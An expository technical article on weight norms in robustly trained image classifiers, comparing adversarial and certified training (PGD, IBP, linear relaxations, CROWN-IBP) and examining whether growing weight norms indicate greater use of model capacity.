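# Weight Norms in Robustly Trained Neural Networks and What They Say About Model Capacity

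## Robust training, weight norms and model capacity

Robust training means fitting a neural network so that small input changes designed to mislead it do not change its answer. Much of the work on it concerns image classifiers. These networks are built from layers, each of which multiplies its input by a matrix of weights learned in training, adds constants and applies a simple non-linear function, usually the ReLU, which turns negative values into zero. Some robust training methods leave the weights large and others keep them small. Researchers can measure this difference with a norm, which is a single number for the size of a weight matrix.

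In *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) trained the same small digit classifier with two methods for provable robustness. Under their own method, CROWN-IBP, the norm of one layer kept growing. Under an older method by Wong and colleagues, it stayed flat and finally dipped while the error climbed, which they wrote was "possibly due to the lack of capacity". They conjectured that the older method over-regularises the network, constraining it so hard that it fits worse than the architecture allows. On this reading, growing weights are a sign that a network is using more of its capacity. This is plausible, but there are several norms to choose from, and "capacity" has more than one meaning.

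### Attacks, guarantees and the objective they share

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input that a person would hardly notice but that makes the classifier misclassify it. To train or test against such changes, researchers first limit their size, usually with an ℓ∞ bound. This bound lets each input value move up or down independently by at most ε, the perturbation radius. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so the permitted changes fill a box in 3,072 dimensions. At ε = 8/255, each value may shift by up to eight of the 255 steps between dark and bright.

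Madry and colleagues gave robust training its standard form in 2018:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

For an image x with true class y, the inner maximum in the formula is the loss L under the permitted change δ that makes it largest. Training chooses the weights θ that minimize the average of this worst-case loss over the data. The loss is normally cross-entropy, which depends only on how far the true class's score leads each of the others. If $m_i$ is its lead over class i, the loss is $\log(1+\sum_i e^{-m_i})$, which is small when all the leads are large. The lowest lead anywhere in the box of permitted changes is the worst-case margin, and as long as it is above zero, no permitted change can make the network misclassify the image.

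The inner maximum is the hard part to compute. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of classifiers with robustness built into their design, cites a proof by Katz and colleagues that complete verification of a ReLU network is NP-complete, so researchers do not expect any exact method to stay fast as networks grow. Training therefore has to approximate the maximum, and the two families of robust training do this differently, one from below and the other from above.

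Adversarial training trains the network on images altered by an attack, usually projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts at a random point in the box, takes a step in the direction that raises the loss fastest, clips the result back into the box and repeats. Because the attack tries only some of the points, the loss at its final point is a lower bound on the worst-case loss and may be far below it. A failed attack therefore doesn't prove that the network would withstand every point in the box. For example, on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, the CIFAR-10 model for a method named MeanSparse classified 75.28% of images correctly under AutoAttack, the standard battery of four attacks, but 73.10% under a stronger attack.

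Certified training minimizes an upper bound on the worst-case loss. It computes a range that provably contains every output the network could produce within the box, then trains on the loss of the worst outputs in that range. Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the method that needs the least computation to find such a range. *CTBENCH*, a benchmark of certified training methods (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025), illustrates it with the toy network $y = 2 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$, where both inputs lie between −1 and 1. The sum lies between −2 and 2, so the ReLU output lies between 0 and 2, and so does y. The range is exact here, but it is often too wide because interval arithmetic does not track dependencies between neurons that share inputs. For example, if two neurons both output the same x, between 0 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other, the result is always 0, but IBP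 returns the interval from −1 to 1. Linear relaxation methods, such as that of Wong and colleagues, track some of these dependencies by enclosing each ReLU whose input could be positive or negative between two straight lines, but they need more time and memory.

A two-class example shows how the two approximations differ. Suppose an attack on an image reduces the true class's lead to 0.5, and a bound guarantees that no attack can reduce it below −0.3. Adversarial training then uses a loss of $\log(1+e^{-0.5})$, about 0.47, and certified training uses $\log(1+e^{0.3})$, about 0.85. The true worst-case loss lies between these values. The image has survived the attack but has no certificate, so whether it is robust remains unknown.

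The same gap appears in the reported scores. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that the answer holds throughout the box. Verified error is 100% minus certified accuracy. The true robust accuracy is at least the certified accuracy and at most the accuracy under attack, but these bounds can be far apart. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026), an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network withstood AutoAttack at ε = 8/255 on 41.62% of the test images, yet a verifier with up to 600 seconds per image could certify none of the first 500. The network's true robust accuracy may therefore be close to 41.62% or far lower.

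Newer certified training methods mix the two approximations. One of them, MTL-IBP, minimises $(1-\alpha)$ times the loss under attack plus $\alpha$ times the IBP loss, so α = 0 gives pure adversarial training and α = 1 gives pure IBP. The mixed loss is not guaranteed to be an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so a slower, tighter verifier has to prove robustness after training. The weight needed on the IBP loss varies greatly with the radius. De Palma sets α to 0.004 at ε = 2/255 and to 0.5 at ε = 8/255.

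### Where the two families stand

The best adversarially trained network on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list at 8/255, published in 2024, classifies 93.68% of images correctly when they are clean and 73.71% under attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counts 98 models on that list, none newer than 2024. Certified accuracy is much lower. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports 35.84% for ReLU networks at 8/255 and 65.08% at 2/255, both higher than earlier ReLU results. SortNet, an architecture that cannot amplify differences between inputs, does better at 8/255, with 40.39%.

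Part of the gap between the families comes from resources, since the leaderboard's top network is very large and was trained on 300 million extra synthetic images. De Palma's comparison removes that advantage by using the same seven-layer architecture for both networks. The adversarially trained network still classifies 78.16% of clean images correctly, compared with 55.13% for the certified one.

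Progress since 2019 has been uneven. Madry and colleagues' 2018 network scores 44.04% on the leaderboard, almost 30 points below the current leader. CROWN-IBP has a verified error of 66.94% at 8/255, or a certified accuracy of 33.06%. Seven years of work on ReLU networks have raised certified accuracy by less than three points at 8/255 and by eleven points at 2/255.

### Measuring the size of a weight matrix

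Three norms recur in the literature on robust networks. For a weight matrix W with entries $w_{ij}$:

- The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of all squared weights, $\sqrt{\sum_{ij} w_{ij}^2}$. It treats the matrix as a plain list of numbers.
- The spectral norm is the largest factor by which W can lengthen a vector, with length in the ordinary Euclidean sense.
- The ℓ∞ induced norm is the largest factor by which W can increase the biggest entry of a vector. It equals the largest sum of absolute weights in any row, $\max_i \sum_j |w_{ij}|$.

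Take the matrix

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The squared weights add up to 4 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 10, so the Frobenius norm is √10, or about 3.16. The rows have absolute sums of 4 and 2, so the ℓ∞ induced norm is 4. The input (1, 1) attains this norm because its largest entry is 1 and W maps it to (4, 0). The spectral norm is the square root of the largest eigenvalue of WWᵀ. This matrix has 8 and 2 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the spectral norm is √8, or about 2.83.

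Which of two matrices is larger can depend on the norm used. The next table compares W with two other matrices, one that is W with a single sign changed and one that triples its input. The last column gives the rank, which is the number of independent directions in a matrix's output.

| Rows of the matrix | Frobenius | Spectral | ℓ∞ induced | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) and (1, −1) | 3.16 | 2.83 | 4 | 2 |
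| (2, 2) and (1, 1) | 3.16 | 3.16 | 4 | 1 |
| (3, 0) and (0, 3) | 4.24 | 3.00 | 3 | 2 |

The tripling matrix is larger than W in the Frobenius and spectral norms but smaller in the ℓ∞ induced norm, so saying that one network has "larger weights" than another is incomplete without specifying the norm.

The ℓ∞ induced norm is the natural choice for ℓ∞ perturbations, and it is directly related to IBP. IBP passes an interval through a layer by multiplying the interval's half-width by the absolute values of the weights. If each input to W is uncertain by 0.1 either way, the outputs are uncertain by 0.4 and 0.2, and the larger figure is 0.1 times the norm. The signs of the weights don't matter, because an ℓ∞ perturbation can shift each input in the worst direction.

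Most image classifiers consist largely of convolutional layers, which have no obvious weight matrix. A convolution slides a small kernel of weights across the image and reuses it at every position. The operation is linear all the same, so one can write it out as a large matrix with one row for each output value. The row holds the kernel's weights in the columns of the inputs that the kernel covers at that position, and zeros everywhere else. A kernel (1, −2, 1) moving along a strip of five pixels has three positions, which gives

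$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -2 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & -2 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & -2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Every row has an absolute sum of 4, so the ℓ∞ induced norm is 4 however long the strip is. The Frobenius norm is 4.24 for this matrix, compared with 2.45 for the kernel alone, and the spectral norm is 3.49. As the strip gets longer, the Frobenius norm keeps growing, while the spectral norm approaches 4. In a real layer with many input and output channels, the ℓ∞ induced norm is the largest total of absolute kernel weights feeding any one output channel. Published Frobenius and spectral norms for convolutions are comparable only if they treat the kernel in the same way.

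### Capacity in three senses

In its simplest sense, a network's capacity is the range of functions it can represent with any choice of weights. This range depends on the architecture, meaning the number of layers, their widths and the connections between them, and training does not change it. The two networks that Zhang and colleagues compared had the same architecture, so in this sense they had the same capacity throughout training.

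In a second sense, capacity is the set of functions a network can compute when its weight norms are limited. A ReLU never increases the difference between two values, so changing each input coordinate by at most ε can move any output by at most ε times the product of the layers' ℓ∞ induced norms. With four layers of norm 2 and ε = 0.3, no score can shift by more than 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 0.3 = 4.8. A lower limit on the norms restricts the network to flatter functions, and learning theory uses such limits to bound test error. The limit determines only which functions are possible, so a network with norms close to it may still compute a very simple function.

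Capacity use is how much of its architecture a trained network uses, such as how many units respond to real images or how many independent directions in a layer carry any signal. These counts need not follow the norms. In the table above, the matrix with rows (2, 2) and (1, 1) has larger ℓ∞ induced and spectral norms than the tripling matrix, yet all its outputs are multiples of (2, 1), so it uses only one direction while the tripling matrix uses two. In trained networks, Mao and colleagues find that certified models have sparser activations, meaning that more of their units output zero.

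The inference from growing weights to greater capacity shifts between these senses of capacity. Zhang and colleagues observed a norm. Over-regularisation is a claim about the second sense, that the training objective kept the network from learning functions that would have solved the task. A flat norm fits that account, but it also fits a network that did not need larger weights. Distinguishing the two would require relaxing the constraint and checking whether the error falls. The rise in verified error at large ε supports the conjecture only weakly, because the two methods differ in how they bound the loss as well as in the weights they produce. The further claim, that the network with growing weights uses more of its capacity, concerns the third sense and requires a count of units or directions. Their plot shows only the verified error and the norm of one layer.

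## Why weights grow or shrink under a robust loss

Zhang and colleagues suspected a lack of capacity because one layer's norm stopped growing while the verified error rose. But the small norm may be a result of the errors rather than their cause, because smaller weights give a lower loss when a network fails on many training images. This argument is derived from the definitions of the loss and the bounds, not from published experiments.

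### Scale, margin and loss

In a ReLU network with L layers and no biases (the constants that a layer adds to its outputs), multiplying every layer's weights by a positive number c multiplies every score by $c^L$, because ReLU(cz) equals c times ReLU(z). In a four-layer network, for example, doubling the weights multiplies each score by 16. The true class's lead also scales by $c^L$ at every point in the box of permitted changes, and so does the worst-case margin m, which is the lowest of these leads.

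Certified bounds on the margin scale the same way. In IBP, the upper and lower bounds at each layer scale with the weights. In a linear relaxation, the lines bounding each ReLU keep their slopes, and their intercepts scale with the neuron's range. So m becomes $c^L m$ whether it is the exact margin, an IBP bound or a linear relaxation bound.

A positive factor cannot change the sign of m. Scaling the whole network up or down therefore leaves its verified error exactly where it was and changes only the loss. With two classes, the loss on an image is $\log(1+e^{-m})$. Differentiating the mean loss over N images with respect to c, at c = 1, gives

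$$\frac{d}{dc}\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \log\!\big(1+e^{-c^L m_i}\big)\Big|_{c=1} = -\frac{L}{N}\sum_i \sigma(-m_i)\,m_i, \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Increasing the weights lowers the mean loss when $\sum_i\sigma(-m_i)\,m_i$ is positive and raises it when the sum is negative. Images that the network classifies correctly under attack add positive terms to the sum, and images that it misclassifies under attack add negative ones.

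Suppose that every margin is either +1 or −1. A robust image then contributes σ(−1), about 0.27, and a failing image contributes −σ(1), about −0.73. The weights grow when the sum is positive, which happens if fewer than about 27% of the images fail, and shrink when it is negative. At 20% failures, the average term is 0.8 × 0.27 − 0.2 × 0.73, or about +0.07, and at 30% it is about −0.03.

The weights stop growing or shrinking once the margins reach a certain size. If a share p of the images fails and all margins have the same absolute size, the loss is lowest when that size is $\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$. The table shows the resulting change in each layer of a four-layer network whose margins start at ±1.

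| Share of images that fail | Best size of the margins | Change in each layer's weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.60 | +46% |
| 5% | 2.94 | +31% |
| 20% | 1.39 | +9% |
| 30% | 0.85 | −4% |
| 45% | 0.20 | −33% |
| 50% or more | 0 | shrink to zero |

The 27% threshold is specific to this example. A robust image can contribute at most 0.28, however large its margin, because its loss is close to zero when the margin is large. A failing image's negative contribution has no such limit, and one with a margin of −3 contributes −2.86, enough to cancel at least ten robust images. With more than two classes, each image's contribution is the sum of the correct class's leads over the other classes, each weighted by the probability the network gives that other class in the worst case. If there are ten classes and all nine leads are +1 on robust images and −1 on failing ones, the threshold rises to about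 44%.

Training does more than rescale a network, but the same sum also determines the actual change in the norm. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, derived an exact formula for a related loss under gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Their calculation uses Euler's theorem for homogeneous functions: if scaling the parameters θ by c scales m by $c^L$, then the product of θ with the gradient of m is Lm. Applied to the logistic loss, summed over the images, it gives

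$$\frac{1}{2}\,\frac{d\|\theta\|_2^2}{dt} = L\sum_i \sigma(-m_i)\,m_i$$

Here $\|\theta\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of all squared weights in the network. The formula also covers adversarial training with an imperfect attack, because PGD training computes the gradient with the perturbed image held fixed. So $m_i$ is the lead at that image, even if another allowed perturbation would make the lead smaller. If the network has biases, the factor $c^L$ still holds when the biases of layer k are scaled by $c^k$.

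The method of computing m can therefore determine whether the norm grows or shrinks. The image in the earlier example, with a lead of 0.5 under attack but a guaranteed lead of only −0.3, contributes +0.19 to the sum in adversarial training and −0.17 in certified training, so with the same weights it pushes the norm up under one loss and down under the other. The choice of certified bound can matter just as much. Zhang and colleagues trained a digit classifier with IBP and verified it at ε = 0.3. The verified error was 10.68% with IBP bounds and 97.77% with the linear relaxation of Wong and colleagues. If training had continued from these weights, the IBP loss would probably have made them grow, and the linear relaxation loss would almost certainly have made them shrink.

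Their plot of the norms fits this account. They raised ε steadily from 0 to 0.3 over 60 epochs (passes through the training data), and the dip under Wong and colleagues' method began at about ε = 0.2. A larger box lowers every worst-case margin, so more terms turn negative and the growth slows, stops and reverses. Under CROWN-IBP the verified error rose little, so the sum would have remained positive. The CROWN-IBP objective can also include a share of the ordinary loss on unperturbed images, whose mostly positive margins add to the growth.

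None of this explains why the error rose. Over-regularisation is still possible, but the dip in the norm adds little evidence for it beyond the error. Recording the sum in each epoch would directly test this explanation of the dip. If the norm fell while the sum was clearly positive, something else must have shrunk the weights.

### Unlimited growth on separated data

If every training image has a positive margin, every term in the sum is positive and the weights never stop growing. Lyu and Li proved this for ordinary training under three main assumptions. The network must be homogeneous, which means that multiplying all its parameters by c multiplies its output by a fixed power of c. ReLU networks without biases are homogeneous. The loss must have an exponential tail, as the logistic and cross-entropy losses do. The training loss must also, at some point, fall low enough to guarantee that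 the network classifies every training example correctly. The proof covers ReLU networks only under gradient flow, and the version for finite steps requires a smooth network.

Under these conditions, the loss tends to zero and the norm tends to infinity. The norm grows very slowly, in proportion to $(\log t)^{1/L}$ after training time $t$. In a four-layer network ($L = 4$), going from $t = 1{,}000$ to $t = 1{,}000{,}000$ doubles $\log t$ and so increases the norm by only about 19%.

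Lyu and Li also showed what happens to the direction of the weights, meaning their proportions to one another. They divided the smallest margin on the training set by $\|\theta\|_2^L$, which removes the effect of scale, and proved that a smoothed version of this normalised margin never decreases once the data are separated. Every limiting direction satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions for the problem

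$$\min_\theta\; \tfrac{1}{2}\|\theta\|_2^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad q_n(\theta)\ge 1 \;\text{ for every training example } n$$

where $q_n$ is the margin on example n. Solving this problem is equivalent to finding the largest normalised margin. The KKT conditions are necessary for a best solution, but in a deep network a point can satisfy them without being the best, so the theorem does not guarantee that training finds the largest margin.

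Researchers call this preference for certain solutions, which is not written into the loss, the implicit bias of training. Gradient descent favors weights that are small for the margin they achieve, even though their norm grows without limit. A growing norm in this phase does not mean that the network is learning more complicated functions, because the norm can keep rising while the direction of the weights, and with it the decision boundary, stays almost fixed.

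Lyu and Li saw the slow phase in convolutional networks trained on the MNIST handwritten digits. With a constant learning rate, the normalised margin was still rising slowly after 10,000 epochs. When they increased the learning rate as the loss fell, the loss dropped below $10^{-800}$ and the margin rose much faster. The margin also rose in networks with biases, which the theorem does not cover.

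Later work has relaxed the assumptions. *Flavors of Margin* (Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues, 2024) extended the result to steepest descent, a family of algorithms that includes gradient descent, and found that the norm used to define the margin depends on the algorithm. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2025) gives margin results for networks that are not exactly homogeneous. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) covers two widely used optimisers, and the weight norm also tends to infinity in all of its results.

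These theorems concern ordinary training, and a large normalised margin does not make a network robust. Lyu and Li noted that for fully connected ReLU networks, the normalised margin gives a lower bound on the Euclidean distance from a training example to the decision boundary, and they observed better robustness after longer training. But the bound can be far below the actual distance, and a bias towards larger margins can lead to a network that is not robust. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir identified settings in which every two-layer ReLU network that satisfies the KKT conditions is vulnerable to small perturbations, even though there are robust networks that fit the same data.

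### Separation with a margin to spare

The adversarial version of this theory is clearest for a linear classifier, where the worst case has a formula. Let the classifier have weight vector w, and let the label y be +1 or −1. The most damaging ℓ∞ perturbation shifts every input value by ε against the sign of its weight, so the worst-case margin is

$$m = y\,w^\top x - \varepsilon\|w\|_1$$

where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. The second term looks like a penalty on large weights, but it sits inside the margin and scales in the same way as the first. If some w makes m positive for every training example, the data are robustly separable, and doubling that w doubles all the worst-case margins. The penalty then affects the direction of w and sets no limit on its length.

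When the perturbation radius is larger, a classifier can need larger weights to reach the same robust loss. *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (Charles, Rajput and colleagues, 2019) contains a simple calculation that shows why. Suppose a unit-length w separates the data with margin γ, and an attacker can reduce that margin by α. Scaling w to length ln(t)/(γ − α) raises every worst-case margin to at least ln t, which brings the robust loss down to 1/t or less. For a loss of at most 0.001 and γ = 1, this length is about 14 when α = 0.5 and about 69 when α = 0.9.

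The same relation holds in actual training. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, analysed gradient descent on the robust logistic loss with any constant step size, where earlier work by Li and colleagues had required steps that shrink exponentially with the number of inputs. They assumed robustly separable data. Let γ now stand for the robust margin, the largest worst-case margin that a unit-length w can guarantee on all the examples. With step size η, the weights' component along the best robust direction after t steps is at least

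$$\frac{1}{\gamma}\,\ln\!\Big(1+\frac{\eta\gamma^2}{2}\,t\Big)$$

The rest of the weight vector grows much more slowly, so in the long run the norm is close to (ln t)/γ.

One of the paper's examples shows that the norm is an unreliable guide to difficulty. The example has two points, (0.5, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.5), both labelled +1. Without perturbations, γ is 0.56 and the norm grows like 1.8 ln t. At the paper's radius of 0.25, γ is 0.25 and the norm grows like 4 ln t. Raising the radius to 0.4 reduces γ to 0.1, and the norm grows like 10 ln t. Above 0.5, no choice of weights can classify either point correctly under every allowed perturbation, and the loss is lowest when all weights are zero. The long-run norm therefore rises as the task gets harder, then drops to zero once the task becomes impossible. The classifier has two weights throughout, so its architectural capacity never changes.

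Growing weights do not guarantee a falling loss either. For any number of steps T and any radius below 2, Feng and Paudice constructed a robustly separable data set on which the robust loss after T steps is still above a fixed positive constant, whatever the step size. The data set is a single example with one large input value and many tiny ones, all smaller than the radius. The ideal classifier gives the tiny values zero weight, but gradient descent moves their weights back and forth across zero. The useful weight grows, as the theorem requires, but the small weights together raise the robust loss enough to cancel the benefit. The loss in this example rises infinitely often, whereas in ordinary logistic regression it eventually decreases at every step.

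Unlimited growth also needs a loss that keeps falling as the outputs grow. Feng and Paudice studied a regression model with two weights, x and y, which outputs y(x + z) for an input z and should output zero when z is zero. Without perturbations, any pair with xy = 0 fits perfectly, so y can be large if x is zero. If an attacker can change z, the output moves by y times the change, so only y = 0 minimizes the robust loss. The regression loss offers no gain from larger margins to offset this pressure to shrink y.

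In *Implicit Bias of Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Lv and Zhu (2022) proved a counterpart to Lyu and Li's theorem for deep homogeneous networks trained on adversarial examples. Their result covers perturbations from PGD and two single-step attacks, the fast gradient method and its sign-based variant, FGSM. Under gradient flow, the limiting direction of the weights satisfies the KKT conditions for maximising the margin on the adversarial examples.

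*The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues, 2024) restates the theorem with its assumptions. One is that multiplying all the weights by the same positive number c does not change the perturbation. FGSM satisfies this because it uses only the signs of the gradient. Without this assumption, the margin at the perturbed image might not scale by a fixed power of c. The more demanding assumption is that the robust training loss tends to zero. This requires every training example to end up with a positive margin under the attack, so the theorem applies to the norm only once the network robustly separates the training data.

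Small experiments can meet this condition. Tsilivis and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer to tell the digit 2 from the digit 7, using 250 images and a radius of 0.2, and reached 100% robust accuracy on the training images. In certified training at large radii, however, CROWN-IBP fails to certify about two thirds of CIFAR-10 test images at 8/255, and unless it certifies a far larger share of the training images, the condition is far from met. In that case, the theorems on unlimited growth do not apply, and the balance between robust and failing images determines how large the weights become.

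Adversarial training may come closer to separation than training on a loose bound, because an attack finds only some of the failures that the bound would count. Even then, a growing norm need not mean better robustness on test images. Tsilivis and colleagues describe robust overfitting, in which the robust error on test images rises again late in training while the error on training images keeps falling. By the scale argument, the better margins on the training images would increase the norm during this phase, unless something such as weight decay limits it.

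The optimiser also influences a network's final weights. Tsilivis and colleagues proved that on robustly separable data, gradient flow on a linear model tends towards the robust classifier with the smallest Euclidean norm, while coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time, tends towards the one with the smallest sum of absolute weights, although the two models can represent the same functions. In simulations with few training examples, the gap between robust training and test accuracy differed by more than 20 percentage points between the methods. In the experiment on the digits 2 and 7, a version of gradient descent that uses only the gradient's signs scored about four points higher in robust test accuracy than ordinary gradient descent, though both had fitted the training images perfectly. Ordinary gradient descent did better for convolutional networks trained on all ten digits.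 A difference in norms between two trained networks may therefore come from the optimiser, even when they share an architecture and a loss.

### Moving scale between layers

So far, scale has meant the size of all the layers together, but Zhang and colleagues plotted the norm of a single layer. In a ReLU network, that norm can change without changing the network's function. Multiplying one layer's weights and biases by 10 makes its outputs after the ReLU ten times as large, and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 cancels the increase. Every score stays the same, and so do the IBP and linear relaxation bounds on the scores, because the intermediate ranges grow by a factor of 10 and then shrink by the same factor.

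If the two layers had ℓ∞ induced norms of 4 and 3, they now have norms of 40 and 0.3. A plot of either layer alone would show a tenfold change, but the product is 12 both before and after, which is one reason to prefer products of layer norms to the norm of a single layer. Lyu and Li similarly divided the margin by the product of the layer norms when they discussed networks whose output scales separately with each layer.

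Gradient descent does not make such changes freely, however. In a network without biases, multiplying just one layer by c multiplies every margin by c. Applying Euler's theorem to one layer at a time gives, under gradient flow,

$$\frac{1}{2}\,\frac{d\|W_k\|_F^2}{dt} = \sum_i \sigma(-m_i)\,m_i \qquad\text{for every layer } k$$

where $\|W_k\|_F$ is the layer's Frobenius norm. The right-hand side is the same for all layers, so their squared norms rise and fall by equal amounts, and the difference between any two of them never changes. If two adjacent layers start with squared norms of 10 and 4, they may reach 30 and 24 but never 1,000 and 0.04, the values after the tenfold rescaling. This holds for robust losses as well as ordinary ones, since the worst-case margin scales with each layer in the same way.

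If two runs start from the same weights and approximately follow gradient flow, a lasting gap between them in one layer's squared Frobenius norm must appear equally in the other layers. The gap therefore reflects a difference in overall scale, which answers much of the objection to plotting a single layer.

This explanation is incomplete because real training takes finite steps, which change the differences between layers' squared Frobenius norms. Each step adds the squared length of a layer's update to its squared norm, and this amount varies between layers. Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight, does not preserve the differences even when the steps are tiny. Zhang and colleagues also plotted the ℓ∞ induced norm, which gradient flow does not tie to the other layers. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) has the same Frobenius norm as the one with rows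 (1, 1) and (0, 0), but the second has twice the ℓ∞ induced norm. A layer's ℓ∞ induced norm can therefore rise because its weights have become concentrated in one row, even if its Frobenius norm has not changed.

### Networks with batch normalisation

Many image classifiers include batch normalisation, which further weakens the link between norm and function. After a convolution, it subtracts each channel's mean over the current batch of images, divides by the channel's standard deviation, then multiplies by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. If the weights w that feed a channel double, the standard deviation doubles too, and the division cancels the change. Apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the output does not depend on the length of w.

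The loss therefore doesn't change along the direction of w, so its gradient g is orthogonal to w. By Pythagoras' theorem, a plain gradient step with learning rate η always makes the vector longer:

$$\|w-\eta g\|_2^2 = \|w\|_2^2 + \eta^2\|g\|_2^2$$

If w is (3, 4), its length is 5. A step of length 1 orthogonal to w increases that length to √26, or about 5.10, whether or not the step improves the classifier.

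Longer weights also make learning slower. Doubling w halves the gradient, because the same change to w turns it through half the angle. The step is half as long and acts on a vector twice as long, so the direction turns only a quarter as far. Only the direction affects the output, so the effective learning rate is $\eta/\|w\|_2^2$. In this setting the norm controls how fast the layer learns but does not limit which functions it can compute.

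Weight decay, which shrinks all weights by a small proportion at every step, counteracts the growth. Write λ for its strength and G for the length that the gradient would have if w had length 1, so that the actual gradient has length $G/\|w\|_2$. Each step then adds about $\eta^2G^2/\|w\|_2^2$ to the squared norm, and weight decay removes about $2\eta\lambda\|w\|_2^2$. The two balance when

$$\|w\|_2^4 = \frac{\eta\,G^2}{2\lambda}$$

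At this equilibrium, the direction turns by about $\sqrt{2\eta\lambda}$ radians per step. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0005, that is 0.01 radians, or a little over half a degree. Momentum and changes in the learning rate change these figures, but the norm still depends on the training settings as well as the data.

The equilibrium can also reverse the relation between error and norm. In a network without normalisation, the weights shrink when many images are misclassified. Under batch normalisation, misclassified images may increase G because they tend to produce larger gradients. The equilibrium norm doubles when G quadruples, so a harder robust task could leave the convolutional weights larger.

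The scales that affect the function are the learned scales of the normalisation and the scale of the final layer, which usually has no normalisation after it. Comparing a convolution's norm across networks therefore requires multiplying each channel's weights by the learned scale and dividing them by the standard deviation. For example, a channel with an absolute weight sum of 4, a standard deviation of 2 and a learned scale of 1.5 has an effective sum of 3.

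## Linear relaxation training and the claim that small norms waste capacity

Zhang and colleagues attributed the flat norm under Wong and colleagues' method to the form of its bound. A linear relaxation replaces the network with a single linear function of the input, and the larger that function's coefficients are, the more the bound subtracts from the margin. Zhang and colleagues argued that training on such a bound pushes the weights down. The effect of large coefficients on the bound follows directly from the algebra, but it is much less certain that reducing them leads to smaller weights in each layer.

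### The cost of large coefficients

A linear relaxation starts from a range [l, u] for the input z of each ReLU. The ReLU is already linear unless this range includes both signs, in which case the neuron is unstable and its output lies between two lines:

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(z-l), \qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1$$

Wong and colleagues make the lower line parallel to the upper one, so its slope α is u/(u − l). CROWN, a relaxation by some of the researchers who later developed CROWN-IBP, sets α to 1 when u is larger than −l and to 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the lines.

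The method then works backwards from the margin. It replaces each ReLU output with its lower line if the output has a positive coefficient in the margin, and with its upper line if the coefficient is negative. Once it has done this for every layer, only a linear function of the input remains. Its coefficients form the row

$$a = w^{(L)}\,D^{(L-1)}\,W^{(L-1)}\cdots D^{(1)}\,W^{(1)}$$

where $w^{(L)}$ computes the margin from the last hidden layer and each D is a diagonal matrix containing the slopes of the chosen lines. Each rival class has its own row, and together these rows make up a matrix A. The worst case then has the same form as for the linear classifier in the previous section, with a in place of w:

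$$m \;\ge\; a\cdot x + b - \varepsilon\|a\|_1$$

where b collects the constants.

Suppose a network has two inputs, x = (0.6, 0.5), and ε = 0.1. The first layer has the rows (2, 2) and (1, −1), and the margin is h₁ − 2h₂, where h₁ and h₂ are the two ReLU outputs. The first ReLU's input lies between 1.8 and 2.6, so this neuron is always active. The second one's input lies between −0.1 and 0.3, so that neuron is unstable. Because h₂ has a negative coefficient, the method uses its upper line, 0.75z + 0.075, and finds

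$$m \;\ge\; 2x_1+2x_2-2\big(0.75(x_1-x_2)+0.075\big) \;=\; 0.5x_1+3.5x_2-0.15$$

At the unperturbed input, the right-hand side is 1.9. The row a is (0.5, 3.5) and its ℓ1 norm is 4, so the perturbation lowers this by up to another 0.4, which leaves a guaranteed margin of 1.5. The true worst-case margin is 1.6, and the margin guaranteed by IBP is only 1.8 − 2 × 0.3 = 1.2.

In the first version of their paper, from June 2019, Zhang and colleagues extended the argument from the rows of A to the layers. They wrote that tightening the bound regularises the ℓ1 norm of each row, and so implicitly regularises the ℓ∞ induced norm of the weight matrices. They presented this as an intuition, and the second step does not necessarily follow. In the example, the two layers have ℓ∞ induced norms of 4 and 3, and their product, 12, is three times the ℓ1 norm of a. The product is an upper limit on that ℓ1 norm,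 so shrinking the layers is one way to reduce it. But weights can also cancel, as they partly do here for the first input, where 2 − 1.5 leaves 0.5.

IBP does not benefit from cancellation, because it takes absolute values at every layer. If both neurons in the example were always active, the perturbation would lower the linear bound by 0.4 and the IBP bound by 0.8. So if linearity alone kept the weights small, IBP should keep them at least as small, but the norm plot shows larger weights under IBP.

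Unstable neurons can give a linear relaxation a looser bound than IBP. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) works through a small network with two inputs between −1 and 1. One of its outputs is the sum of ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂), which always lies between 0 and 2. The relaxation of Wong and colleagues gives a range from −1 to 3, whereas IBP gives 0 to 4. IBP has the better lower limit because it keeps each ReLU output at or above zero, while the relaxation's lower line runs below zero. A larger radius makes more neurons unstable, so a linear relaxation could be much looser at ε = 0.3 than at ε = 0.1.

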